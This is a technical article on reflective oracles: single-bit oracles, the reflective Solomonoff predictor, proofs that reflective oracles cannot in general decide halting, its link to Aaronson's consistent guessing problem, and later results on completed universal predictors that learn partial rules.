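The multibit oracle is more convenient than a single-bit oracle but no more powerful. Fallenstein credits a researcher named only as Marcello with using three tricks to build a multibit oracle from a single-bit one. By March 2015 there was a simpler method. According to jessicata's summary, single-bit oracles can replace multibit ones if they are queried for conditional probabilities given the previous bits.

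A hypothesis now reads the bits so far and either returns only the next bit or never returns anything, instead of printing a whole string. The three programs then become the following machines.

| Input | A returns | B returns | C returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | nothing, loops | 1 |

Wyeth and colleagues prove that this form covers every estimable measure $\nu$. The machine estimates $\nu(x1)/\nu(x)$ and flips coins to return 1 with that probability. If $\nu(x)=0$, the estimate may never finish, in which case the oracle fills in the next bit. This doesn't affect the measure, because $x$ already has probability 0. But the form does not cover everything on Levin's list. Without an oracle, next-bit machines can produce exactly those semimeasures whose conditional probabilities a program can approximate from below, and Solomonoff's $M$ is not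 one of them.

The single-bit form appears in two papers that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, announced in April in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015). One of them, *Reflective Oracles*, is mainly about game theory and at first considers only machines that return a bit with probability 1. For these, Fallenstein and colleagues require the oracle to answer 1 if the machine's probability of returning 1 is above $p$, and 0 if it is below $p$.

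These two conditions can't apply to all machines. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, repeats the query on "yes" and returns 1 on "no". If there is any chance of a "no", the machine eventually returns 1 with probability 1, so the oracle must always answer "yes". But if the oracle always answers "yes", the machine never returns anything, so its probability of returning 1 is 0 and the oracle must always answer "no".

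In Appendix B of the paper, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists under a modified second condition. The oracle has to answer 0 only if

$$\mathbb{P}(M\text{ does not return }0)<p.$$

This probability counts every run that never returns a bit as if it had returned 1. The oracle therefore has to answer 0 only when this probability is below $p$. The new conditions are the same as the original pair for machines that always return a bit, but they are stronger overall because they also apply to machines that might not halt. They are equivalent to the two conditions that Leike and colleagues later took as their definition.

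The proof is the one for the multibit oracle with a single number $E_M$ in place of a measure. $E_M$ is 1 for a machine that has returned 1 and 0 for one that has returned 0, and otherwise it follows the one-step conditions. At a fixed point,

$$\mathbb{P}(M\text{ returns }1)\ \le\ E_M\ \le\ \mathbb{P}(M\text{ does not return }0).$$

The machine that ruled out the original conditions is no longer a counterexample. The oracle always answers "yes" about it, the machine loops, and $E_M$ can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

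This proof gives slightly more than the two conditions require, because each machine and input has a single crossover value, with "yes" at every threshold below it and "no" at every threshold above it. The definition by Leike and colleagues doesn't require a single crossover. Suppose a machine returns 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loops. Under their definition, an oracle could answer "no" at the threshold 0.1 and "yes" at 0.2. A binary search for the crossover can then end at different points on different runs, and they take the average of these points as the completed probability of a 1.

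Wyeth and colleagues return to the stricter version, which they call a *step* reflective oracle, partly because the looser one is hard to extend to alphabets with more than two symbols. With a step oracle, the binary search always converges to the same value. The search only passes the machine's description to the oracle and never runs the machine, so it can't get stuck in a loop.

Two machines with the same real output probabilities may still have different crossover values. Leike and colleagues describe the completion as consistent, meaning that a machine that runs other machines gets the same completion as they do. This holds if the machine gets their bits by querying the oracle, but the definition doesn't guarantee it if the machine simulates them step by step. When a program loops without querying the oracle, its simulation loops too, and the oracle may complete the program with 1s and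 the simulation with 0s.

### The reflective Solomonoff predictor

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, the other 2015 paper, uses next-bit hypotheses for prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues first turn every machine $M$ into a machine $N$ that never loops. $N$ uses the same coin flips and threshold questions as the protected run of 2014, but doesn't need to test for loops first. If $M$ has the crossover value $v$ on input $x$, then $N$ returns 1 with probability $v$ and 0 with probability $1-v$. Each bit is therefore at least as likely under $N$ as under $M$.

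To predict the bit after $x$, the predictor does the following.

1. Draw a machine at random, favouring short ones, and convert it to its non-looping version $N$.
2. Work out the probability that $N$, run bit by bit, would have generated $x$. Accept $N$ with that probability. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run $N$ on $x$ and return its bit.

Step 2 is *rejection sampling*, and it carries out Bayes' rule. Let $w_i$ be the chance of drawing the machine $N_i$, and $N_i(x)$ the probability that it generates $x$. A single round ends with the acceptance of $N_i$ with probability $w_iN_i(x)$. Among the rounds that end in acceptance, the share of $N_i$ is therefore

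$$\frac{w_i\,N_i(x)}{\xi(x)},\qquad\text{where}\quad \xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,N_j(x).$$

This is the posterior probability of $N_i$ given $x$. The predictor returns 1 with probability $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, so it predicts exactly as the mixture $\xi$ does, and $\xi$ dominates every hypothesis with its weight as the constant. (The draw in step 1 works for weights that a program can calculate to any precision, which excludes some of those common in Solomonoff induction.)

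The predictor can skip calculating the probability in step 2 by having $N$ generate a fresh string as long as $x$ and accepting if the two match. This wouldn't be safe with a machine that might loop. In the three-program example after 01, the predictor accepts A and B whenever it draws them and always rejects C. A round succeeds with probability 3/4, so the predictor needs 4/3 rounds on average. The predictor returns 0 with probability $\tfrac23+\tfrac13f$, as with the multibit prior.

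One of the hypotheses is a machine that returns fair coin flips, which gives every string a positive probability. Each round therefore has a positive chance of acceptance, so the predictor returns a bit with probability 1. The predictor is also an oracle machine that reads a string and returns the next bit, so it is one of its own hypotheses. When other machines query the oracle about the predictor, the answers reflect the predictor's actual probabilities, with nothing filled in.

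The theorem in the paper's slides is that the predictor converges to perfect predictions in any environment that an oracle machine can generate. The slides' test case is an environment $D$ that queries the oracle for the bit to which the predictor gives less probability, then outputs that bit. Whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability other than 1/2, $D$'s next bit is certain and the predictor has given it less than 1/2, so the predictor's log loss exceeds $D$'s by more than 1 bit. If $D$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$, dominance limits the expected total excess loss to at most $\ell$ bits, so on average the predictor gives 1 a probability other than 1/2 fewer than $\ell$ times. From some point on, it gives 1 a probability of exactly 1/2.

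An example with only two hypotheses shows how a mixture of infinitely many can arrive at exactly 1/2. One hypothesis is a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and has weight 0.9. The other is $D$, which has weight 0.1 and makes a query about the predictor that mixes the two. Suppose that $D$ generates the sequence.

| Bit | Posterior weight of $D$ | Predicted chance of 1 | Real chance that $D$ returns 1 |
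|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

At the first bit, the biased coin alone contributes $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ to the probability of a 1, so that probability is above 1/2 whatever $D$ does. The oracle therefore returns the answer "above 1/2" with probability 1, and $D$ returns 0. The same happens at the second bit.

By the third bit, $D$ has enough weight to move the prediction to either side of 1/2. If $D$ were certain to return 0, the predicted chance of a 1 would be 0.21, and $D$ should have returned 1. If $D$ were certain to return 1, the prediction would be 0.95, and $D$ should have returned 0. To be consistent, the oracle must answer at random, with the bias that makes the prediction exactly 1/2. $D$ then returns 1 with probability 0.39, and the biased coin raises the prediction to 1/2. As the weight of $D$ approaches 1, the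 biased coin contributes less, and the real chance of a 1 approaches 1/2.

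## Why reflective oracles cannot in general serve as halting oracles

A reflective oracle gives reliable answers about any machine that returns a bit, but Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that no single method can use every reflective oracle to determine which programs never return one. Their proof uses a reflective oracle whose answer probabilities are limit-computable. Some other reflective oracles do decide halting for ordinary programs, because the definition leaves some answers open and these can be chosen to encode which programs halt.

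### Searching for an oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that reflective oracles exist but gives no way to find one. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the completed probabilities seemed as if they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, meaning that no finite stack of halting oracles could compute them.

Leike and colleagues instead search through finite approximations. They list all possible questions $(T,x,p)$ as $q_1,q_2,\dots$. A *$k$-partial oracle* covers only the first $k$ questions, and for each one, its probability of answering 1 is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. For $k=1$, the single question has three possible values: 0, 1/2 and 1. (Both papers count two.) For $k=2$, each of the two questions has five possible values, so there are 25 partial oracles.

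To test a $k$-partial oracle, we run the machines from the first $k$ questions with it, under the following rules.

1. Each machine runs for at most $k$ steps.
2. Suppose it asks one of the first $k$ questions, and the partial oracle gives the answer 1 with probability $v$. Then the machine receives 1 with probability $v-2^{-k}$ and 0 with probability $1-v-2^{-k}$, counting negative values as 0. Otherwise the run ends without output.
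3. If it asks any later question, the run ends without output.

This gives each machine a *measured* probability of returning 1 and of returning 0. The partial oracle passes if it satisfies the two conditions for a reflective oracle with these measured probabilities in place of the real ones. That is, it must answer 1 with certainty to $(T,x,p)$ if the measured probability of a 1 is above $p$, and 0 with certainty if the measured probability of a 0 is above $1-p$. The test takes finite time because it involves finitely many runs of at most $k$ steps each.

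(The margin $2^{-k}$ comes from Wyeth and colleagues. The 2016 paper defines a margin half as large, which is too small for one of its lemmas.)

A $(k+1)$-partial oracle *extends* a $k$-partial oracle if it changes each of the first $k$ values by at most $2^{-k-1}$. The search starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes, extends it to a 2-partial oracle that passes, and so on. If no extension passes, the search goes back a level and tries another partial oracle there.

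For example, suppose that the liar machine $L$ takes ten steps to return a bit and that its question about itself is first on the list. Up to stage 9, $L$ doesn't finish in time, so the test doesn't restrict the value $v$ for this question. At stage 10, the measured probability that $L$ returns 1 is $1-v-1/1024$, and the measured probability that it returns 0 is $v-1/1024$. If the first is above 1/2, $v$ has to be 1, and if the second is above 1/2, $v$ has to be 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

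Therefore, only the values 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass. A branch that kept $v$ at 0 until stage 9 can only raise it to 1/1024, so the search has to backtrack. Later stages narrow the range further around 1/2, the value every reflective oracle has here.

### Why the search never needs to know whether a machine loops

The test counts only output that a machine has already produced. A looping machine never adds to the measured probabilities, so it never causes a partial oracle to fail. The search treats it exactly like a slow machine that hasn't returned a bit yet. When a slow machine does return a bit, that output counts, and the search may have to backtrack.

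Some branch always passes, because rounding the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle to the nearest multiple of $2^{-k}$ at each level gives one that does. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding changes a probability by at most $2^{-k-1}$, less than the margin, so the measured probabilities never exceed the real ones. If the measured probability of a 1 is above $p$, the real one is too, so the reflective oracle answers 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves this value unchanged. The same reasoning applies to 0.

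There are only finitely many partial oracles at each level. If a partial oracle has an infinite chain of passing extensions, the search never abandons it. Otherwise, the search eventually exhausts its extensions and abandons it. So the choice at each level changes only finitely often, although no program can determine which change is the last.

Once the choices have settled, each answer probability changes by at most $2^{-k-1}$ from level $k$ to the next, so it converges. The limit is a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine's real probability of returning 1 is above $p$. The measured probabilities never fall along a branch, because each new level allows another step and another question, and the smaller margin makes up for the change in the values. They converge to the real probability, so they exceed $p$ from some level on. Every later partial oracle that passes must then answer 1 with certainty,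 so the limit must too.

A program can run this search and report the current value for any question, which makes the oracle limit-computable. This construction gives an oracle under the looser 2016 definition, which does not require answers to switch from 1 to 0 at a single threshold. To get a step oracle, Wyeth and colleagues add checks to the test. For example, the probability of answering 1 must never rise as the threshold rises, and for each machine and input at most one threshold may have a random answer. These checks inspect only the finite table, so they also take finite time.

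### Computing the oracle's answer instead of asking for it

Leike and colleagues use this oracle to prove their Corollary 7, which states that no oracle machine $T$ decides halting for ordinary programs with every reflective oracle. To decide halting, $T$ must take the code of a program $p$ and return 1 with probability above 1/2 if $p$ halts, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if it doesn't.

(As printed, the corollary only requires $T$ to return 1 with probability below 1/2 if $p$ doesn't halt. That version is false, because a machine that simply runs $p$ and returns 1 when $p$ halts meets the requirement. The proof uses the stronger condition.)

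Suppose there were such a machine $T$, and let $O$ be a limit-computable reflective oracle.

1. Ask $O$ about $(T,p,1/2)$. If $p$ halts, $T$ returns 1 with probability above 1/2, so $O$ answers 1 with certainty. If $p$ doesn't halt, $T$ returns 0 with probability above 1/2, so $O$ answers 0 with certainty. A machine with access to $O$ can therefore decide halting with one call, and the result involves no randomness.
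2. A machine that can decide halting can compute any limit-computable function to any precision. In particular, a machine with access to $O$ can compute the probability that $O$ answers 1 to any given question.
3. Let $T'$ be the machine that obtains its own code and computes, to within 1/3, the probability $a$ that $O$ answers 1 to $(T',\epsilon,1/2)$. If the result is above 1/2, $T'$ returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1.
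4. $T'$ always halts and always returns the same bit. If that bit is 1, the first condition for a reflective oracle requires $a=1$. The computed value is then at least 2/3, so $T'$ returns 0. If the bit is 0, the second condition requires $a=0$. The computed value is then at most 1/3, so $T'$ returns 1. Both cases are contradictions, so there is no such $T$.

$T'$ resembles the liar machine, but a fair coin doesn't help here, because $T'$ computes the number $a$ instead of querying the oracle with its question. Even if $a$ were 1/2, the computation would give the same result on every run, so $T'$ would return a fixed bit.

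The proof assumes only that $O$ is reflective and limit-computable, so no machine can use a limit-computable reflective oracle to decide halting, even if the machine is designed for that particular oracle.

A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable. If an ordinary program could estimate an oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, $T'$ could run that program in step 3 without needing to decide halting, and step 4 would lead to the same contradiction. Limit-computable reflective oracles are therefore uncomputable, even though they are too weak to decide halting.

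### A reflective oracle that does decide halting

Corollary 7 rules out a method for deciding halting that works with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles do decide halting for ordinary programs. The derivation below applies an existence theorem by Fallenstein and colleagues to a case their paper doesn't discuss.

Like the theorem for the multibit oracle, this one lets us fix some answers in advance and gives correct answers to the remaining questions. Here, we can fix the answers to any set of questions. The paper states the theorem for machines that halt with probability 1, but the proof also covers machines that may not halt. The theorem does not guarantee that the answers we fixed are correct, so we have to check them separately.

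For each ordinary program $p$ that flips no coins, let $N_p$ be the machine that runs $p$ and returns 1 if $p$ halts. For every threshold $t$, fix the answer to $(N_p,\epsilon,t)$ as 1 if $p$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can compute this list of answers, but the list exists, which is all the theorem requires.

- If $p$ halts, $N_p$ returns 1 with certainty. The first condition requires the answer 1 for every threshold below 1, and we have fixed that answer. The second condition never applies, because $N_p$ has no chance of returning 0.
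- If $p$ doesn't halt, $N_p$ never returns anything. The probabilities of returning 1 and 0 are both 0, so neither condition applies and the answer 0 is allowed.
- $N_p$ never consults the oracle, so the answers that the theorem supplies for other questions can't change what $N_p$ does.

The last point makes the fixed answers safe. Wyeth and colleagues give a more general version in which the machines may query the oracle, but only about one another. One can then fix any answers about these machines that satisfy the conditions, and extend those answers to a reflective oracle for all machines.

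The completed oracle is therefore reflective, and we can decide whether $p$ halts by querying it once on $(N_p,\epsilon,1/2)$. By the proof of Corollary 7, this oracle can't be limit-computable.

The same trick can store any infinite sequence of bits, such as a list of which ordinary programs are circle-free. If a machine loops on every input, the oracle's answers about input $n$ can store the $n$-th bit. Wyeth and colleagues likewise note that for every probability measure, some reflective oracle makes it computable. No single oracle does this for all measures, because there are only countably many machines.

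But we can't build in correct answers for all the machines that consult this oracle, as the retry machine shows.

### Does randomness hide the answer?

Leike and colleagues explain Corollary 7 by saying that the oracle may sometimes randomise, which removes enough information that its output no longer decides halting. But a reflective oracle can answer freely both at exact equality and where a machine fails to return a bit. We can test which freedom matters by looking at oracles that have only one of them.

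The 2014 oracle may randomise only at exact equality, and it decides halting for ordinary programs. So randomising at equality doesn't hide the answer.

The oracle with built-in answers confirms this. It is reflective, so it has to answer the liar machine's question by flipping a fair coin, yet it still decides halting. It can do so because we chose the informative answer wherever reflectivity left its answer about a machine $N_p$ open.

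This leaves the oracle's freedom in answering questions about machines that never return a bit. If a program $p$ doesn't halt, a reflective oracle may answer 1 to the question about $N_p$, the same answer it would give if $p$ halted. It can do this deterministically. The paper's remark is right if "randomise" includes this freedom, since answering at random is one way to use it.

### The consistent guessing problem

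To complete the test, we need an oracle that never randomises but may give any answer about programs that don't halt. Scott Aaronson described one in the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. In his *consistent guessing problem*, the input is a program that returns a bit or runs for ever. If the program returns a bit, the solution must give that bit. If it runs for ever, the solution must still give a bit, but it can be either one.

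No ordinary program can solve this problem. If one could, a second program could use it to guess what any given program returns when run on its own code, and then return the opposite bit. When run on its own code, the second program would always return a bit, and that bit would have to both match the guess and differ from it, which is impossible.

Aaronson used the problem to prove Rosser's theorem, which says that a formal system able to describe Turing machines can't be both complete and consistent. A system that was both would solve consistent guessing, because one could search its proofs until it proved or disproved that a given program returns 1. The usual argument from the halting problem also needs the system to prove only true statements. (A reader pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same proof.)

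A halting oracle easily solves consistent guessing. Aaronson asked in the comments whether the reverse is true, and Andrew Drucker replied with a sketch of a proof that it isn't. Drucker tried to build a guessing oracle in stages, so that at each stage one more machine would fail to decide halting with it. If a stage got stuck, every remaining way of guessing would lead that machine to the right answers. An ordinary program could then decide halting by trying them all, which is impossible. He soon found a gap in the sketch. A machine might never give a wrong answer after finitely many guesses but still run forever on some infinite series of guesses. He later wrote a paper with a full proof.

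Jessica Taylor, who had worked on the 2016 result, found the paper hard to follow and gave another proof. Suppose that some machine $D$ decides halting whichever consistent guessing oracle it uses.

1. Take any machine $M$ that consults a halting oracle, and replace each call with a run of $D$. The new machine $M'$ consults a guessing oracle instead. It halts under every consistent guessing oracle if $M$ halts, and under none of them if $M$ doesn't.
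2. An ordinary program can confirm that $M'$ halts under every consistent guessing oracle, if it does. Taylor describes the runs of $M'$ by a list of logical axioms, with one variable for each guess, one for each state that $M'$ might reach, and one for the statement that $M'$ halts. The axioms require each guess to match any bit that the program in question returns, and each state to lead to the next. The statement that $M'$ halts follows from the axioms exactly if $M'$ halts under every consistent guessing oracle. In that case it has a finite proof, and a program can search for it.
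3. A halting oracle can decide whether this search succeeds. It would therefore decide halting for machines that consult a halting oracle, which is impossible.

Step 2 works for the same reason the search for a reflective oracle does. The axioms depend only on programs that have returned a bit, so neither requires knowing which programs never will.

Consistent guessing therefore does not in general reveal whether a program halts, even though it involves no randomness. As with reflective oracles, a particular guessing oracle can still decide halting, for example by always guessing 0 about programs that never return a bit. As a commenter on Aaronson's post noted, the guesses about such programs can even encode information that no halting oracle could compute.

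### From guesses to reflective oracles and back

A reflective oracle solves consistent guessing with a single call. Given a program, we take the machine that runs it and returns its bit, and ask the oracle whether that machine returns 1 with probability above 1/2. If the program returns a bit, the answer is that bit. Otherwise the answer is still 0 or 1, but it may be random, so a machine that needs the same guess twice has to store it.

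Conversely, a consistent guessing oracle can guide the search for a reflective oracle so that it never backtracks. When the search has to choose between two extensions, $u$ and $v$, it queries the guessing oracle about a program that explores the extensions of both, level by level, and returns 1 if those of $v$ run out first and 0 if those of $u$ do. The search chooses $u$ if the guess is 1 and $v$ if it is 0.

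If only one of two extensions can continue forever, the program returns a bit, and the guess leads to the right choice. If both can, the program never returns, but either choice will do. With more than two extensions, the search compares the chosen one with the next until none are left. A machine with any consistent guessing oracle can therefore compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle to any precision.

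A method for deciding halting with every reflective oracle would therefore give a method that works with every guessing oracle, and vice versa. So Corollary 7 and the theorem about consistent guessing are two forms of the same result.

The low basis theorem, a standard theorem of computability theory, implies the stronger result that there is a consistent guessing oracle such that a halting oracle can decide which machines that consult the guessing oracle halt. If we use this guessing oracle to guide the search, we get a reflective oracle such that a halting oracle can similarly decide which machines that consult the reflective oracle have any chance of returning a bit. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof for machines that share an oracle, because the machines that consult this reflective oracle can't consult the halting oracle.

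The table lists what a machine can decide with each kind of oracle. "Some" means that the result depends on how the oracle answers about programs that never return a bit.

| Oracle | Whether an ordinary program halts | Whether an ordinary program prints for ever | Whether machines that consult this oracle halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting oracle for ordinary programs | yes | no | no |
| Turing's oracle of 1939 | yes | yes | no |
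| Reflective oracle of 2014 | yes | yes | no |
| Reflective oracle, limit-computable | no | no | no |
| Reflective oracle, any | some | some | no |
| Consistent guessing oracle, any | some | some | no |

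## Universal prediction with completed programs since 2025

A predictor needs a probability for every next bit, including the bits after a program has stopped printing. Completion supplies these probabilities, so the predictor doesn't need an oracle that decides halting. The papers of 2015 and 2016 established this for two symbols and computable weights. Later work extended it to larger alphabets and to Solomonoff's weights, and proved that the completed predictor learns some rules that Solomonoff's prior fails to learn.

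### One crossover value for each machine and string

Under the 2016 definition, a binary search for a completed probability may end at different points on different runs, and the completion is the average of these points. Wyeth and colleagues explain how a machine can compute that average using a second machine, which runs the search and returns 1 with the probability it finds. The second machine always returns a bit, so the oracle's answers about it switch at a single threshold, which equals the average. A search on the second machine finds that threshold.

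A step oracle makes this detour unnecessary, because a search on the original machine always converges to the machine's single crossover value. Each question halves the remaining interval, so ten questions are enough to find that value to within a thousandth, even if the machine loops.

The stricter definition is most useful for alphabets with more than two symbols. With two symbols, one search is enough, because the probability of a 0 is one minus the probability of a 1. With three symbols, the oracle has to answer questions about each. If its answers about a looping machine were unrestricted, it could put the probability of each symbol above 0.9.

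Wyeth and colleagues require crossover values $q_a$, $q_b$ and $q_c$ that add up to 1, each at least as large as the machine's probability of returning the corresponding symbol $a$, $b$ or $c$. If a machine returns $a$ with probability 0.5 and $b$ with probability 0.25, and otherwise loops, the values could be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fixed-point proof also works with a list of probabilities instead of a single number, and some of these oracles are still limit-computable.

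In games, players may have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a single oracle and assign each machine a type, which specifies the symbols it may return. The completed probabilities add up to 1 over those symbols, and any other output counts as no output. Giving each player a separate oracle doesn't work directly, since each oracle would have to answer questions about machines that consult the others.

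Even a step oracle may complete the same semimeasure in different ways, because each question to the oracle contains a machine's code and no condition links the answers about different codes. For example, if two machines loop on every input without consulting the oracle, the oracle may complete one to a machine that prints only zeros and the other to a fair coin.

### Weights that are known only from below

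The reflective Solomonoff predictor of 2015 uses rejection sampling, which needs weights that a program can estimate to any precision. Solomonoff induction often uses the weights $2^{-K(T)}$ instead, where $K(T)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $T$'s code and halts. These weights are only lower semicomputable.

Suppose that a 50-bit program has just printed the code of $T$. This proves that $T$ has weight at least $2^{-50}$. But a 30-bit program may still be running, and if it later prints the same code, this lower bound rises to $2^{-30}$. Ruling this out would require a halting test for the 30-bit program, so the halting problem still affects the weights even though the oracle has completed all the hypotheses.

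Such weights add up to less than 1, since otherwise they would be estimable, as any lower semicomputable measure is. Dividing by the total doesn't help, because the total can only be approximated from below.

One could avoid the problem by choosing simpler weights. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a computable prior is enough if we only want the predictions to converge. But the choice of prior affects the error bound. Suppose the code of $T$ contains a table of a million zeros. A prior based on code length may allow a million bits of excess loss before the predictor has learned $T$. The weight $2^{-K(T)}$ may reduce this to a few hundred bits, because a short program can print the table.

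### A predictor that divides by its own completed probability

Write $\bar T(x)$ for the probability that the completed version of $T$ generates the string $x$, which is the product of the completed probabilities of its bits. The mixture we want is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_T w_T\,\bar T(x),$$

with lower semicomputable weights $w_T$. A machine with the oracle can approximate $\xi(x)$ from below. To predict the next bit $a$, however, it needs $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$, and a lower bound on the denominator is the wrong kind of bound.

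Theorem 20 of Wyeth and colleagues solves this by replacing the denominator. They state it for strategies in games, but the same construction works for predicting sequences. Their machine $Q$ does the following on input $x$.

1. Obtain its own code.
2. Use the oracle to estimate $\bar Q(x)$, the probability that the completed version of $Q$ itself generates $x$.
3. Approximate $\xi(xa)/\bar Q(x)$ from below for each next bit $a$.
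4. Return $a$ with that probability, and run forever with any probability left over.

Step 2 involves only binary searches. It is not circular, because $Q$ queries the oracle about its own code and never runs itself. The oracle has a crossover value for $Q$ on every input, so $Q$ can estimate $\bar Q(x)$ to any precision. The rising lower bounds on $\xi(xa)$ then give rising lower bounds on the quotient.

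In step 4, $Q$ generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Whenever the lower bound for a bit rises, $Q$ assigns that bit another piece of the interval, as long as the increase. It returns a bit as soon as the number is certain to lie in one of that bit's pieces. If the number lies in the part that $Q$ never assigns, $Q$ searches forever.

We also have to check that the two probabilities in step 4 never add up to more than 1. Their sum is $\xi(x)/\bar Q(x)$, so we need $\bar Q(x)\ge\xi(x)$. This is true for the empty string, where $\bar Q(\epsilon)=1$ and $\xi(\epsilon)$ is the sum of the weights. If it is true for $x$, it is also true for $xa$, because completion never lowers a probability:

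$$\bar Q(xa)=\bar Q(x)\,\bar Q(a\mid x)\ \ge\ \bar Q(x)\,\frac{\xi(xa)}{\bar Q(x)}=\xi(xa).$$

One of the hypotheses is a fair coin, so $\xi(x)$ is always positive and $Q$ never divides by zero. The last inequality also gives dominance, since $\bar Q(x)\ge\xi(x)\ge w_T\bar T(x)$ for every machine $T$. $Q$ is itself an oracle machine, so its completion $\bar Q$ is one of the hypotheses $\bar Q$ dominates.

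Suppose the programs A, B and C have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and leave out all other machines, including $Q$. The outputs of A and B begin with 01, and the output of C begins with 11. On the empty string, $Q$ therefore returns 0 with probability 3/4, returns 1 with probability 1/8, and loops with the remaining probability of 1/8.

If the oracle assigns the missing 1/8 to the bit 0, then $\bar Q(0)=7/8$. On input 0, where A and B both print a 1 next, $Q$ returns 1 with probability $(3/4)/(7/8)=6/7$ and loops with probability 1/7, so the same 1/8 is missing again one bit later. If the oracle assigns the 1/8 to the bit 1, nothing is missing after 0, but $Q$ loops half the time on input 1. Normalising would instead give 0 and 1 probabilities 6/7 and 1/7 as the first bit, which preserves their ratio of 6 to 1, whereas the oracle need not preserve it.

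The construction gives a dominant predictor, but it doesn't make the weights computable. This matters for Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. With lower semicomputable weights, the draw may never finish. Wyeth and colleagues considered using the oracle to complete each weight separately, but they don't know whether the completed weights would sum to 1. Their result for Thompson sampling therefore assumes estimable weights that sum to 1.

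### A rule about every second bit

Dominance guarantees good predictions when one of the hypotheses generates the whole sequence. But a rule may determine only part of a sequence. For example, every even bit may repeat the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11..., while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Ideally, a universal predictor would still learn to predict the even bits.

Kusum begins with a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who proved that Solomonoff's prior $M$ can fail to learn that each even bit of a sequence copies the bit before it. They built such a sequence by using the predictions of $M$ to choose the odd bits. At infinitely many even positions, $M$ gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. They also proved that the normalised prior learns every computable rule of this kind.

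The normalised prior gives the correct bit its share of the total probability that $M$ assigns to the two bits. This share tends to 1, so the probability that $M$ gives to the wrong bit tends to 0. Together, the two results imply that the probability the correct bit still lacks at these positions is missing mass, because programs that stop printing there carry a fixed fraction of the weight.

The usual comparison argument also fails. Let $\nu$ be a hypothesis that copies the predictions of $M$ at odd positions and assigns probability 1 to the repeated bit at even positions. If $M$ dominated $\nu$, the product of the probabilities that $M$ assigns to the even bits would stay above a positive constant, so those probabilities would tend to 1. They don't, so $M$ does not dominate $\nu$. Calculating $\nu$ requires the conditional probabilities of $M$, which no program can approximate from below.

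A completed predictor can serve as an ingredient in its own hypotheses. Let $\bar Q$ be the predictor from Theorem 20, which Kusum uses throughout, and let $\nu$ copy its forecasts at odd positions. An oracle machine can estimate those forecasts to any precision and return a bit with the right probability. So $\nu$ is one of the hypotheses that $\bar Q$ dominates, say with constant $2^{-B}$. The forecasts at odd positions cancel, which leaves

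$$\prod_{\text{even }t}\bar Q(\text{correct bit at }t)\ \ge\ 2^{-B}.$$

The predictor therefore learns the rule, giving the repeated bit a probability below 1/2 at most $B$ times, even if an adversary who knows every forecast chooses the odd bits.

### Clipping the forecasts

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only restrict the next bit's probability. Each rule consists of two computable functions, $l(x)$ and $u(x)$, and requires the probability of a 1 after $x$ to lie between them. Where a rule imposes no restriction, $l(x)=0$ and $u(x)=1$. Setting both to 0 requires the next bit to be 0, and setting both to 1 requires it to be 1.

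Let $\mu$ be any probability measure that obeys the rule, whether or not it is computable. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's $t$-th forecast to the permitted interval, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside. Then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}d_t^2\Big]\ \le\ \big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2,$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The sum is finite on average, so the distances tend to 0 with probability 1.

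The proof compares the predictor with a clipped version of itself, which raises forecasts below $l(x)$ to $l(x)$, lowers forecasts above $u(x)$ to $u(x)$, and leaves the rest unchanged. An oracle machine can compute the clipped forecasts, so the clipped version is also a hypothesis in the class. Dominance then limits the clipped version's total advantage over the predictor in logarithmic loss to $K(l,u)+C$ bits.

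It remains to show that each bad forecast uses up some of this allowance. Suppose that the forecast is $p=0.4$, while the rule requires at least 0.6. The clipped forecast is $c=0.6$. If the real probability of a 1 is $r$, the average advantage from clipping is

$$r\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}.$$

This increases with $r$, and $r$ is at least 0.6, so the advantage is at least about 0.081, its value at $r=0.6$. Pinsker's inequality, which relates logarithmic loss to the distance between probabilities, gives a general lower bound of $2(c-p)^2$, here 0.08. If $K(l,u)+C$ were 100 bits, the predictor could miss the permitted interval by more than 0.2 at most 866 times on average.

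Rules may therefore be random as well as deterministic. If each even bit copies its predecessor with probability 0.9, independently of everything before it, the predicted probability of a copy tends to 0.9 with probability 1. The odd bits can again follow any law. The same theorem applies to a classifier that receives inputs from an unknown source and predicts only their labels.

Vanessa Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster for a more general class of incomplete models. Kusum's theorem is about the reflective Solomonoff predictor itself, and bounds the error by the length of the rule. An appendix extends the theorem to events involving the next $m$ bits, with a bound roughly $m$ times as large.

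Comparisons of this kind also prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, without assuming that the sequence follows a rule. Suppose the predictor keeps giving forecasts near 0.7, but only 60 per cent of those bits are 1s. A hypothesis that slightly lowers every such forecast would gain an unlimited advantage over the predictor, which dominance rules out. Kusum uses weights that fall to zero at the ends of the chosen range of forecasts, so that a machine can compute the adjustment from estimates.

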